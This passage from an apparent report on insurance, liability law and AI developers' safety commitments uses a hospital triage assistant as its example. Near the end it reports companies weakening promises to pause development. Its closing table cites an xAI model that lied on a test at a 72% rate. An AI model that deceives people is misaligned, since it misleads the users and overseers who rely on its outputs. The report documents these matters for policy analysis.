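Suppose the hospital group buys a guarantee that the assistant will rank no more than 2% of urgent patients too low. Once a year, independent nurses grade 1,000 urgent cases, and the insurer pays if they find 29 or more errors, the same threshold as in the earlier warranty example. This year they find 35, or 3.5%. With 10,000 urgent patients a year, the assistant has probably made about 150 more errors than the guarantee allows. The insurer pays $2,000 for each of these to cover extra nursing and rechecking records. That comes to $300,000, and after a $50,000 deductible the group receives $250,000.

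Nobody has to prove negligence or work out why the model got worse. Reinsurance News reports that this lets Munich Re's aiSure settle claims quickly. But like the developer's warranty, the guarantee pays nothing for a patient's death if the assistant met its target. The insurer will also sometimes have to pay because of bad luck, which would cost it roughly $5,000 a year on average if the true error rate were 2%.

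Munich Re sells this kind of cover to both vendors and deployers. A vendor can promise its customers a level of performance and have Munich Re pay when the model misses it, so the customers no longer depend entirely on the vendor's finances. A deployer can also insure its own losses from a model it has bought or fine-tuned. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 99.9% performance guarantee for detecting credit card fraud. Fraud detection is fairly easy to score because the bank usually finds out which payments were fraudulent. A guarantee for triage would cost more to administer because triage errors are harder to score.

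### The new exclusions

Most companies that use AI have only ordinary insurance policies, which neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. They never set a price for the AI risk in these policies, and many are now trying to exclude it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, wrote generative AI exclusions that US insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 1, 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

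Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's wording removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation might be enough. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions. It judged that one Berkley exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, applies to 39 of the threats. On a cautious reading, the ISO exclusions apply to only three, though a court might read them more broadly.

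AIG has sought permission to exclude AI from its cover but told reporters that it had no current plans to do so. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover without an explicit AI exclusion, through definitions or questions on the application form. The hospital group should check its malpractice policy as well, since a missed heart attack would probably fall under that and the ISO wording applies only to general liability.

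The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, adapted a table from the broker Aon that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. It marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded, but a company needs only one of its policies to cover a loss, and some types, such as crime insurance, aren't meant to cover harms like a patient's injury. The table shows bodily injury from AI defects as still insurable under general and product liability policies, although it dates from before the ISO exclusions took effect.

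### What the new policies cover

Several insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. HSB, part of Munich Re, announced one for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. Armilla (2026), which arranges cover for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit in January. Testudo launched a policy that month and later raised its limit from $8.5 million with backing from QBE and Atrium. Munich Re and Mosaic jointly offer aiSure, which has a limit of €15 million according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

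| Seller | What it pays for | Published limit | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Missed performance targets, and legal claims such as discrimination or copyright | €15 million for the joint product with Mosaic | Review of the model's development and past performance |
| HSB | Lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury | None | Available only through partner insurers' business policies, once regulators approve |
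| Armilla | Third-party claims over model errors, agents' mistakes, leaked data and property damage, plus some regulatory costs | $25 million per organisation | Independent certification of the AI system comes with each policy |
| Testudo | Third-party claims over AI-generated output, including legal costs | $9.25 million per company | None |

A $5 million accident fits within all three published limits, so the hospital group should worry more about the policy wording than the limits. HSB covers bodily injury, but its examples include a cleaning robot that hits a customer and no wrong medical decisions. Munich Re mentions AI that prioritises patients, but only as a possible source of discrimination claims. Armilla lists healthcare as a priority sector and includes traditional general liability cover, but describes its model-error cover in terms of financial loss. Before paying a premium,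 the group should get written confirmation that the policy covers an injury caused by a wrong urgency level.

Companies that rent a model can find it especially hard to get insurance. According to CSIS, an AXA XL addition to cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model more easily when its customer controls it.

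Leung and colleagues classified policies by what insurers say publicly, and warn that the contracts probably cover less. One accident may also involve several policies, which gives each insurer a reason to argue that another's policy should pay. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer now sell a cyber policy and an AI policy together, with rules set in advance for dividing claims between the two policies.

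### Why deployers barely appear in the loss data

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are few for AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which insurance brokers' clients that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

Deployers may have had few serious accidents, but their losses are also harder to see than a copyright suit against a famous developer. A hospital that settles with a family over a patient's death will often keep the terms confidential, and sometimes nobody will realise that the software contributed. Lawsuits can come years after an accident. Oxford Economics adds that public incident databases are weakened by their reliance on crowdsourcing and by inconsistent standards.

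Some evidence points to hidden losses. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. Each professional may have many clients, so the share of companies that had a loss could be much lower than a fifth. If each had 50 clients, a yearly chance of under 0.5% per client would produce the same result.

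Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* also finds that AI lawsuits first targeted developers but now increasingly centre on the organisations that use AI. The number of cases depends heavily on what researchers count. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) lists 426 AI cases, mostly over copyright and other creative work. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* cites a count of more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States alone between 2020 and 2025.

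The lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that deployers are safe. Suppose 1,000 hospital groups together have ten accidents a year, but only one becomes public. An insurer that set its price from public reports would charge $5,000 for a policy that should cost $50,000. It would lose money quickly and might then stop selling the cover just as hospitals had come to depend on it.

The size of a typical loss is just as uncertain. CSIS notes that false AI content cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. An insurer can learn little from either case about the likely losses at a hospital.

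### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurers have sometimes reduced the harm they pay for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the dangers of electricity. In another case, researchers pooled medical malpractice claims and drew lessons that helped reduce deaths sharply, while insurance became easier to get.

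AI changes too fast for insurers to wait for decades of claims data. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test AI systems themselves and base premiums on the results, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks. Trout and colleagues also call for shared incident data and common standards, and think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit from a market for AI insurance. The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, though not all of them endorse everything in the paper.

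In an earlier article, Trout was more cautious. Insurance creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to prevent harm to outweigh this effect. Insurers can use deductibles, individually priced premiums, monitoring and the threat of refusing a claim. They can also fail by charging too little to win business, or by encouraging policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less with small risks and accidents that harm a company's own customers, where market pressure already helps.

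Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in a 2025 study that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but enforced their security requirements poorly. By reimbursing ransoms, the insurers may have helped finance more attacks.

There are signs of the same problem with AI. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of AI agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests underwriters aren't looking very closely.

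The case for insurance is stronger for a triage desk than Trout's general rule about customers might suggest. A patient with chest pain can't shop around for a hospital with better software, so market pressure is weak. Insurance could help even more with a start-up that would go bankrupt after an accident, because a premium makes it pay for the risk beforehand. But the start-up has little reason to buy a policy unless its customers or the law require it.

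### One flaw, hundreds of claims

Correlated losses are the hardest case for these arguments. Suppose the insurer sells its $50,000 policy to 1,000 hospital groups, and half of each group's risk comes from a model flaw that would cause an accident at every group using that model. If all the groups used the same model, the insurer would face a 0.5% chance each year of $4 billion in claims, which is 80 years of premiums.

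By spreading its customers evenly over three developers, the insurer could limit the claims from one flaw to about $1.3 billion. It could hardly spread them further, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The insurer would still need to have that $1.3 billion available. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting the money at risk, it would cost about $107,000 per customer, more than twice the whole premium. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, might charge less because they can use the same money to cover earthquakes and storms, but their capital is also limited.

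Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders from one model's failure, although an individual deployer's claim might still succeed.

An exclusion like this could leave the hospital group with very little cover. The model produces every urgency level, so an insurer could describe almost any mistake as an upstream failure. The group should ask for an exclusion that depends on scale, such as one that applies only when the same defect leads to claims from at least 50 policyholders within a year. Alternatively, the insurer could cap its total payments for one defect and divide the money among the claimants. With a cap of $400 million, each group using the faulty model would get about 30% of its claim.

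The exclusion also undermines the argument that insurers improve safety, because an insurer that won't pay for shared flaws has little reason to prevent them. An insurer that did pay could make the hospital more careful, but it couldn't repair the model.

Trout's proposal therefore targets developers. It would require the largest of them to insure against catastrophes, and would not let them rely on a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Trout would prefer them to use a specialised mutual insurer that they own together, but doubts that one will appear without government intervention.

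Developers' existing insurance is far too small to protect all their customers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If a flaw hurt 1,000 hospital groups and they split the whole sum equally, each would get $300,000, less than a quarter of the lowest guarantee that would justify the reviews. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, which would not spread the risk beyond the company.

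Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not cover such losses alone, as the United States did for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. An AI backstop would be harder to design than the one for nuclear power, because a reactor accident happens at a known site, while a flaw in a model can affect thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

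### Which safety commitments insurers can check

Some insurers already ask for safety measures. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters make customers answer structured questions about how they govern AI. Leung and colleagues found that employment insurers want documented controls against bias, and that AIUC links its cover to an AIUC-1 audit. These requirements mostly concern testing and paperwork. CSIS also quotes a mid-2025 survey of the Lloyd's market in which respondents admitted that underwriters were collecting little data on how customers used AI.

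Insurers could check the safety commitments that developers want more directly.

| Commitment | Evidence an insurer could use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to permitted uses | A random sample of requests to the model | Patient confidentiality |
| Leave filters on | The developer's record of the settings | The developer has to share it |
| Have nurses review rankings | Simulated patients with deliberate errors in the assistant's rankings | Nurses may recognise the tests |
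| Report incidents | A comparison of incident reports with claims | Accidents that lead to no claim |
| Accept a safety withdrawal | Dated records of fallback drills | A drill is easier than a real shutdown |

The simulated patients would be better evidence of nurse review than a log of clicks. If the assistant ranks 100 simulated urgent patients too low and the nurses correct 90 of those rankings, the insurer can use the 90% correction rate to set the premium. The hospital would have to keep these tests out of the live queue so that no real patient waits longer because of them.

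Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model developers to monitor customers' safeguards. That would make filter settings easy to verify, but a hospital that won't let the developer keep its records may not want an insurer to see them either. The hospital could agree to share only the settings and the test scores.

Insurers will reward only the commitments that reduce their own payouts. A hospital that lets a model's developer look for attackers across many accounts may help protect the public, but this won't lower its malpractice claims, so the hospital shouldn't expect a discount for it.

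## Legal protection for deployers and legal limits on contracts

A state could limit what injured patients may claim, to reward the hospital group for the measures that insurers have little reason to reward. The state can also cancel terms in contracts the group has already signed.

### What each protection does in a lawsuit

Suppose the family of the patient with the missed heart attack sues the hospital group for $5 million. Immunity would end the case early, even if the group had been careless, unless the family showed that an exception applied, such as one for recklessness. An affirmative defence can also defeat the claim, but the group must prove the facts behind it, for example that a nurse reviewed every ranking. A rebuttable presumption only sets the court's starting assumption, for example that the assistant was not defective, which the family could then disprove. A period to cure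 gives a company time to fix a breach before a regulator can sue, so it would not affect the family's case.

A presumption that a product is sound gives less protection than it appears to, because people who sue over a product normally have to prove it was defective anyway. In some courts the presumption also disappears once the other side produces enough evidence to contest it, which a family with a good expert witness could probably do. The presumption would mostly help the hospital group get weak claims dismissed before trial.

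Existing law gives some protection to hospitals that follow recognised standards. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that US courts have long accepted industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and that following them can help a company avoid punitive damages. There are exceptions, including a case in which a company followed industry standards but failed to deal with a remaining risk it knew about. A hospital that knew about the problem with notes in two languages and did nothing could be in a similar position.

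### Texas's defence and its limits

A chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has provided a statutory defence since January 1, 2026. The chapter bans a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully. It also requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, though in an emergency they may do so later.

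A company is not liable under the chapter if it discovers its own violation through means such as testing, feedback from others, or an internal review, provided in the case of a review that it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework is not enough on its own, although Fryc describes the defence that way. A hospital with complete NIST paperwork that first heard of its violation from the attorney general would not qualify on that ground. The condition is sensible because it rewards companies for looking for problems, but the defence doesn't expressly require them to fix what they find.

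The chapter also presumes that companies used reasonable care and gives them 60 days to cure a violation. A hospital that forgot to tell patients about the assistant could avoid a penalty by starting to tell them, changing its policies and sending the attorney general a statement with supporting documents. Otherwise it would owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.

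None of this would help the hospital group against the family, because only the state can enforce the chapter and the defence applies only to the state's claim for penalties. So L in the decision rule would stay close to $5 million.

### State bills on product liability

Two state bills would have more effect on private lawsuits. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would let people sue over defective AI products. Deployers with a reasonable risk management policy consistent with industry best practices would get a rebuttable presumption that the product was not defective.

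Maryland's bill requires the deployer to have "implemented and adhered to" its policy, while Illinois's requires only that it have "designed and implemented" one. If the hospital's policy required nurse review but the night staff skipped it, the hospital would lose the presumption in Maryland and might keep it in Illinois. Both bills also exclude small businesses from the definition of a deployer, with thresholds of 20 employees and 10,000 users, so a small clinic might get no presumption.

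The presumption would apply only to lawsuits under the new acts. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) confirms that House Bill 712 would leave existing claims in place, so the family could still sue for ordinary negligence. The family might prefer the new claim, because under Maryland's current negligence law a patient who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing, whereas the bill would only reduce the award. The hospital group would therefore get partial protection against a lawsuit that the same bill had made possible.

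The Illinois bill would reduce the damages a deployer owes by the developer's share of responsibility. This reduction is more valuable to deployers than the presumption. If the developer's carelessness caused 60% of a $5 million harm, the hospital group would owe $2 million.

Under both bills, a deployer that substantially changes a product can become liable in the developer's place, but a use the developer intended doesn't count as a change. A deployer that trains a model on old triage notes would therefore have less risk of liability if the supplier's terms allow triage.

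Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows no action on the Maryland bill after a hearing in February, and the legislature's regular session ended in April. FastDemocracy's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) lists the addition of co-sponsors in April as the last recorded step for the Illinois bill, which was then still in the Senate. The Illinois bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends in January 2027. Fryc describes a similar proposal in Vermont, and one in Washington State that would give companies a presumption of compliance for following NIST's framework or ISO 42001.

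### The RISE Act would protect developers

The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2081*), would give developers immunity for errors their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which sets out how the model is meant to behave, and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes. They could withhold trade secrets only if these were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

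The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important failure. Suppose it learned on March 1 that the model omits details from notes in two languages. If the flaw harmed a patient on March 20, the developer would probably still be immune. If it had published nothing by April 10 and another patient died because there was no warning, it would lose its immunity for that death.

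Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that the professionals themselves would remain fully responsible. The hospital group would give up claims for money in exchange for information. On standard terms, it would lose little, and learning about the language problem could save it an average of $30,000 a year. But a group that had negotiated a real warranty against triage errors could lose that warranty, because the immunity would apply to "any claim arising under State law" over such an error.

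Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

An Illinois bill would give developers a different immunity. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) says that developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, would not be liable for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met further conditions. The bill went to a Senate committee in February. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic took a different position.

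### Colorado's limits on indemnities

Colorado has moved away from safe harbors. Its 2024 AI law offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework. A large AI developer challenged that law in court in April 2026, with support from the US Justice Department (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

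The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that a 60-day cure period replaced the old defences. The cure provision expires in 2030, and the attorney general need not offer the period to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The new law also provides that complying with it is no defence to claims under other laws.

When automated technology contributes to unlawful discrimination, the new law divides fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Most of the law does not apply to hospitals' decisions about patients, but it does apply to their hiring.

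Suppose the hospital group uses a start-up's tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs in Colorado. A 58-year-old nurse applies, gets a low ranking and is not hired. The group must have given notice that it uses the tool, and it must explain the tool's role within 30 days after the decision. The nurse can then correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, ask a qualified person to reconsider the decision.

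If the group forgot to send explanations to 500 applicants and each counted as a separate violation, it could face a penalty of up to $10 million. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives a maximum of $20,000 per violation. The attorney general would normally let the group fix the mistake first.

The nurse's own lawsuit must rely on existing discrimination law, because the new law creates no private right to sue. Suppose the court finds that the start-up's tool marked applicants down for long careers, and that the group ignored its recruiters' complaints about this. If the court awards $300,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the start-up and 40% to the group, the start-up owes $180,000 and the group owes $120,000.

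Suppose the group had signed a contract like OpenAI's, agreeing to cover any claim related to its own application. Without Colorado's new law, the group might have had to pay the whole $300,000. The law voids the clause to the extent that it covers the start-up's own discrimination.

The result would be very different if the start-up had sold the tool only for scheduling interviews. *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) stresses that a developer's liability depends on the intended use.

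| | Sold for ranking applicants | Sold only for scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up owes | $180,000 | Nothing |
| Hospital group owes | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Group's promise to cover the start-up | Void for the start-up's own discrimination | Can be valid if the start-up met its documentation duties |

The ban on indemnities also prevents a guarantee that the group might have wanted. The start-up cannot promise to pay the group's $120,000, even if the group agrees to test the tool every month in return. The start-up could still offer a rebate or do the testing itself, and both companies may legally buy insurance.

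If the start-up goes bankrupt, either the nurse or the hospital group will have to bear its $180,000. Goodwin reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability, under which the nurse could collect the full amount from either company. The text is less definite, because it creates no such liability but leaves existing law in place. Who bears the loss may therefore depend on the underlying discrimination claim.

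Goodwin expects the ban on shifting blame to encourage developers and deployers to test their systems, because each will have to pay for its own mistakes. It also expects developers to define intended uses more clearly. Developers could define those uses very narrowly, which would put more of the risk back on deployers. The company that trained the underlying model may avoid liability altogether, since a component supplier does not count as a developer if it did not actually know that its component was part of such a system.

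### Federal and European limits on contracts

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would cover many more harms, including physical and financial injury. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends. The bill would bar developers from including contract terms that waive a deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from their products, but it doesn't define an unreasonable limit. A court might well consider the hospital group's $200,000 cap unreasonable because it would cover only 4% of a $5 million loss, though the developer could answer that the group had chosen a cheap contract.

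The bill would also let a deployer leave a lawsuit if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay instead. It could then seek repayment from the developer, but would recover little if the developer had no money. A hospital that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could therefore take on much more risk than one that rented a model from a large American company. The bill would not remove a hospital's liability for malpractice under state law.

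The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that injure people, even if the manufacturers were careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) notes that the test for a defect takes account of reasonably foreseeable use and of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If a manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

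A contract cannot reduce what an injured person may claim under the directive, so a developer's liability cap would not bind the patient's family, though it could limit what the hospital recovers from the developer. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a shutdown. The hospital would still benefit if the family sued the manufacturer instead. But a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can itself become the manufacturer, so a hospital that retrains a model should ask its supplier to approve the changes in writing.

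### Proposals to put liability on frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the models. It has drafted two bills that legislatures could adopt to reverse this.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, even after routine fine-tuning or prompt-writing by a customer. The hospital group could therefore adapt a model in these ways without becoming the manufacturer, but it could still be jointly liable if its own conduct helped cause the harm. Following a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. The act would also void customers' promises to indemnify frontier developers for liability under it.

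Voiding those promises could weaken some safety commitments. In the earlier example, the hospital group did the nurse reviews only because it would otherwise have had to reimburse the developer for a $500,000 award after an accident. A court could restore part of the incentive by giving careless hospitals a larger share of the blame. If groups that skipped the reviews had to pay 60% of the award and groups that did them paid nothing, the reviews would be worth $56,000 a year, still less than their $60,000 cost. The developer could also threaten to cut off access.

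The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a second bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt deployers. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. If a shared flaw in triage assistants killed one patient at each of 100 hospitals within a year, the families would not have to prove that the model was defective, but they would have to if it killed only 99 patients and did no other serious harm. The developer might also be unable to pay, which is why Trout wanted to make insurance compulsory.

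States can sue developers under existing law. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

### Whether protection buys care

Supporters of safe harbors argue that protection gives companies a reason to take precautions that outsiders can check. As Haykel describes the theory, developers have more reason to let auditors see how they work if openness no longer exposes them to lawsuits. Critics reply that companies will do whatever paperwork the law requires and leave the people they injure to bear the losses. The Maryland Association for Justice's *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), from the state's trial lawyers, objected that House Bill 712 tied its presumption to best practices rather than "actual safety outcomes". Elena Gurevich, a lawyer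 quoted by PPC Land, warned that the Illinois immunity bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals".

Trial lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but the hospital example supports both sides. Suppose the $5 million loss is all patients' claims, and a safe harbor blocks all of them. A written policy costs $5,000 a year. The reviews still cost $60,000 and halve the 2% chance of an accident.

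| What the law requires for protection | Group's cheapest choice | Group's average yearly cost | Patients' average uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor exists | Skip the reviews | $100,000 | None |
| A written policy | Write it and skip the reviews | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Proof that nurses did the reviews | Do the reviews | $60,000 | $50,000 |

If the law requires proof of the reviews, the group will do them without any payment from the developer, but patients will lose an average of $50,000 a year in compensation. If the group had to pay patients that money itself, the reviews would cost it $110,000 in total, and it would do better to refuse the deal and skip them. The state or the developer would then have to contribute at least $10,000 a year.

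Haykel also questions safe harbors because they are voluntary, so the riskiest developers may stay out, and because the science of AI reliability may be too immature for anyone to know which precautions deserve protection. Haykel suggests also considering a presumption against developers. If an injured person showed that an AI agent had departed from published best practices, the developer would have to prove that it complied with the applicable standards or took reasonable precautions.

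Partial protection may not win over businesses either. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists an association of property insurers among the opponents of House Bill 712. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, objecting in *House Bill 712* (2026) to the "sweeping and unprecedented" liability it would create.

### Older bargains

Ohio passed a similar safe harbour for cybersecurity in 2018. When customers sue a company over a data breach, the company has an affirmative defence if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. It is hard to tell whether the law has made companies more secure, because those that adopt such programmes may have been more careful to begin with.

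The US vaccine injury programme combines protection for manufacturers with compensation for the injured. In the 1980s, lawsuits led some companies to stop making childhood vaccines. The economist Richard Manning found in 1994 that litigation costs explained nearly all of a steep rise in the price of one vaccine. Under a 1986 law, people injured by most routine vaccines must claim from a fund before they can sue the manufacturer. They don't have to prove fault to claim from the fund, which is paid for by a tax on each dose. But compensation can be slow. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years to resolve.

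A similar fund for AI accidents would need another way to make hospitals careful. Suppose 1,000 hospital groups paid equal contributions to a fund that gave each family $250,000, the vaccine programme's payment for a death. One group's reviews would save the fund an average of $2,500 a year but would lower that group's own contribution by only $2.50. Vaccine makers need a government licence for each product, so vaccine safety does not depend on lawsuits alone. US regulators review some medical software, but they do not license general-purpose models this way.

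Studies of medical malpractice disagree on whether hospitals become less careful when they owe less in damages. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped certain damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that patient safety gradually worsened compared with other states. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) found no such decline after caps, but some evidence that care improved when the law held doctors to a higher clinical standard. If higher standards also improve care when hospitals use AI, the conditions for a safe harbor may matter more than how much liability it removes.

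## Whether safety promises are kept and how to enforce them

Where no law sets the standard of care for AI, a deployer often has only the developer's public promises to rely on. A hospital group that picks a developer for its safety record needs to know how often developers keep such promises and what it can do if a developer breaks one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and publishing models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company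 had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 23%, because its text awards Palantir no points for this and its tables award full marks.)

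The overall average is somewhat inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Without the four questions on labelling, the average would be about 47%. The results on public reporting matter more to a deployer. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Even OpenAI got no points for reporting its model's specific limitations or appropriate uses, which is the information a hospital most needs.

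A company may score low even if it kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since the company might have taken the same steps anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require companies to report on their progress. The White House Accord of 2026 at least provides for outside auditors.

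### Weakened promises to pause

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorse the option of an industry-wide pause, but neither has promised to stop first.

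Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading penalises open-weight models. The grades are therefore partly opinion, but anyone can check the weakened promises by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

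Anthropic's policy is the best documented. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold;
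- governments had acted slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness;
- a single company might find it impossible to provide the safeguards that later models would need.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

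Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they point out that the company kept its existing protections, and that a footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They conclude that being honest about these limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

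### Breaking a promise and revising one

A developer breaks a safety promise if it acts against the version in force, but it can revise the promise first under its own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the *Responsible Scaling Policy* propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that elects most of the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so customers may get no advance warning. The policy's July edition lists four further versions since February.

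Some cases are hard to classify. Gallagher, who writes about the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes disputes over xAI and OpenAI. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covers an earlier dispute over Anthropic's safety levels. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations late.

| Promise | What happened | Breach or revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would evaluate its models every three months | It finished one round three days late in 2024 | Minor breach |
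| xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test | A week later it released a coding model that scored 72% | Apparent breach, though xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model |
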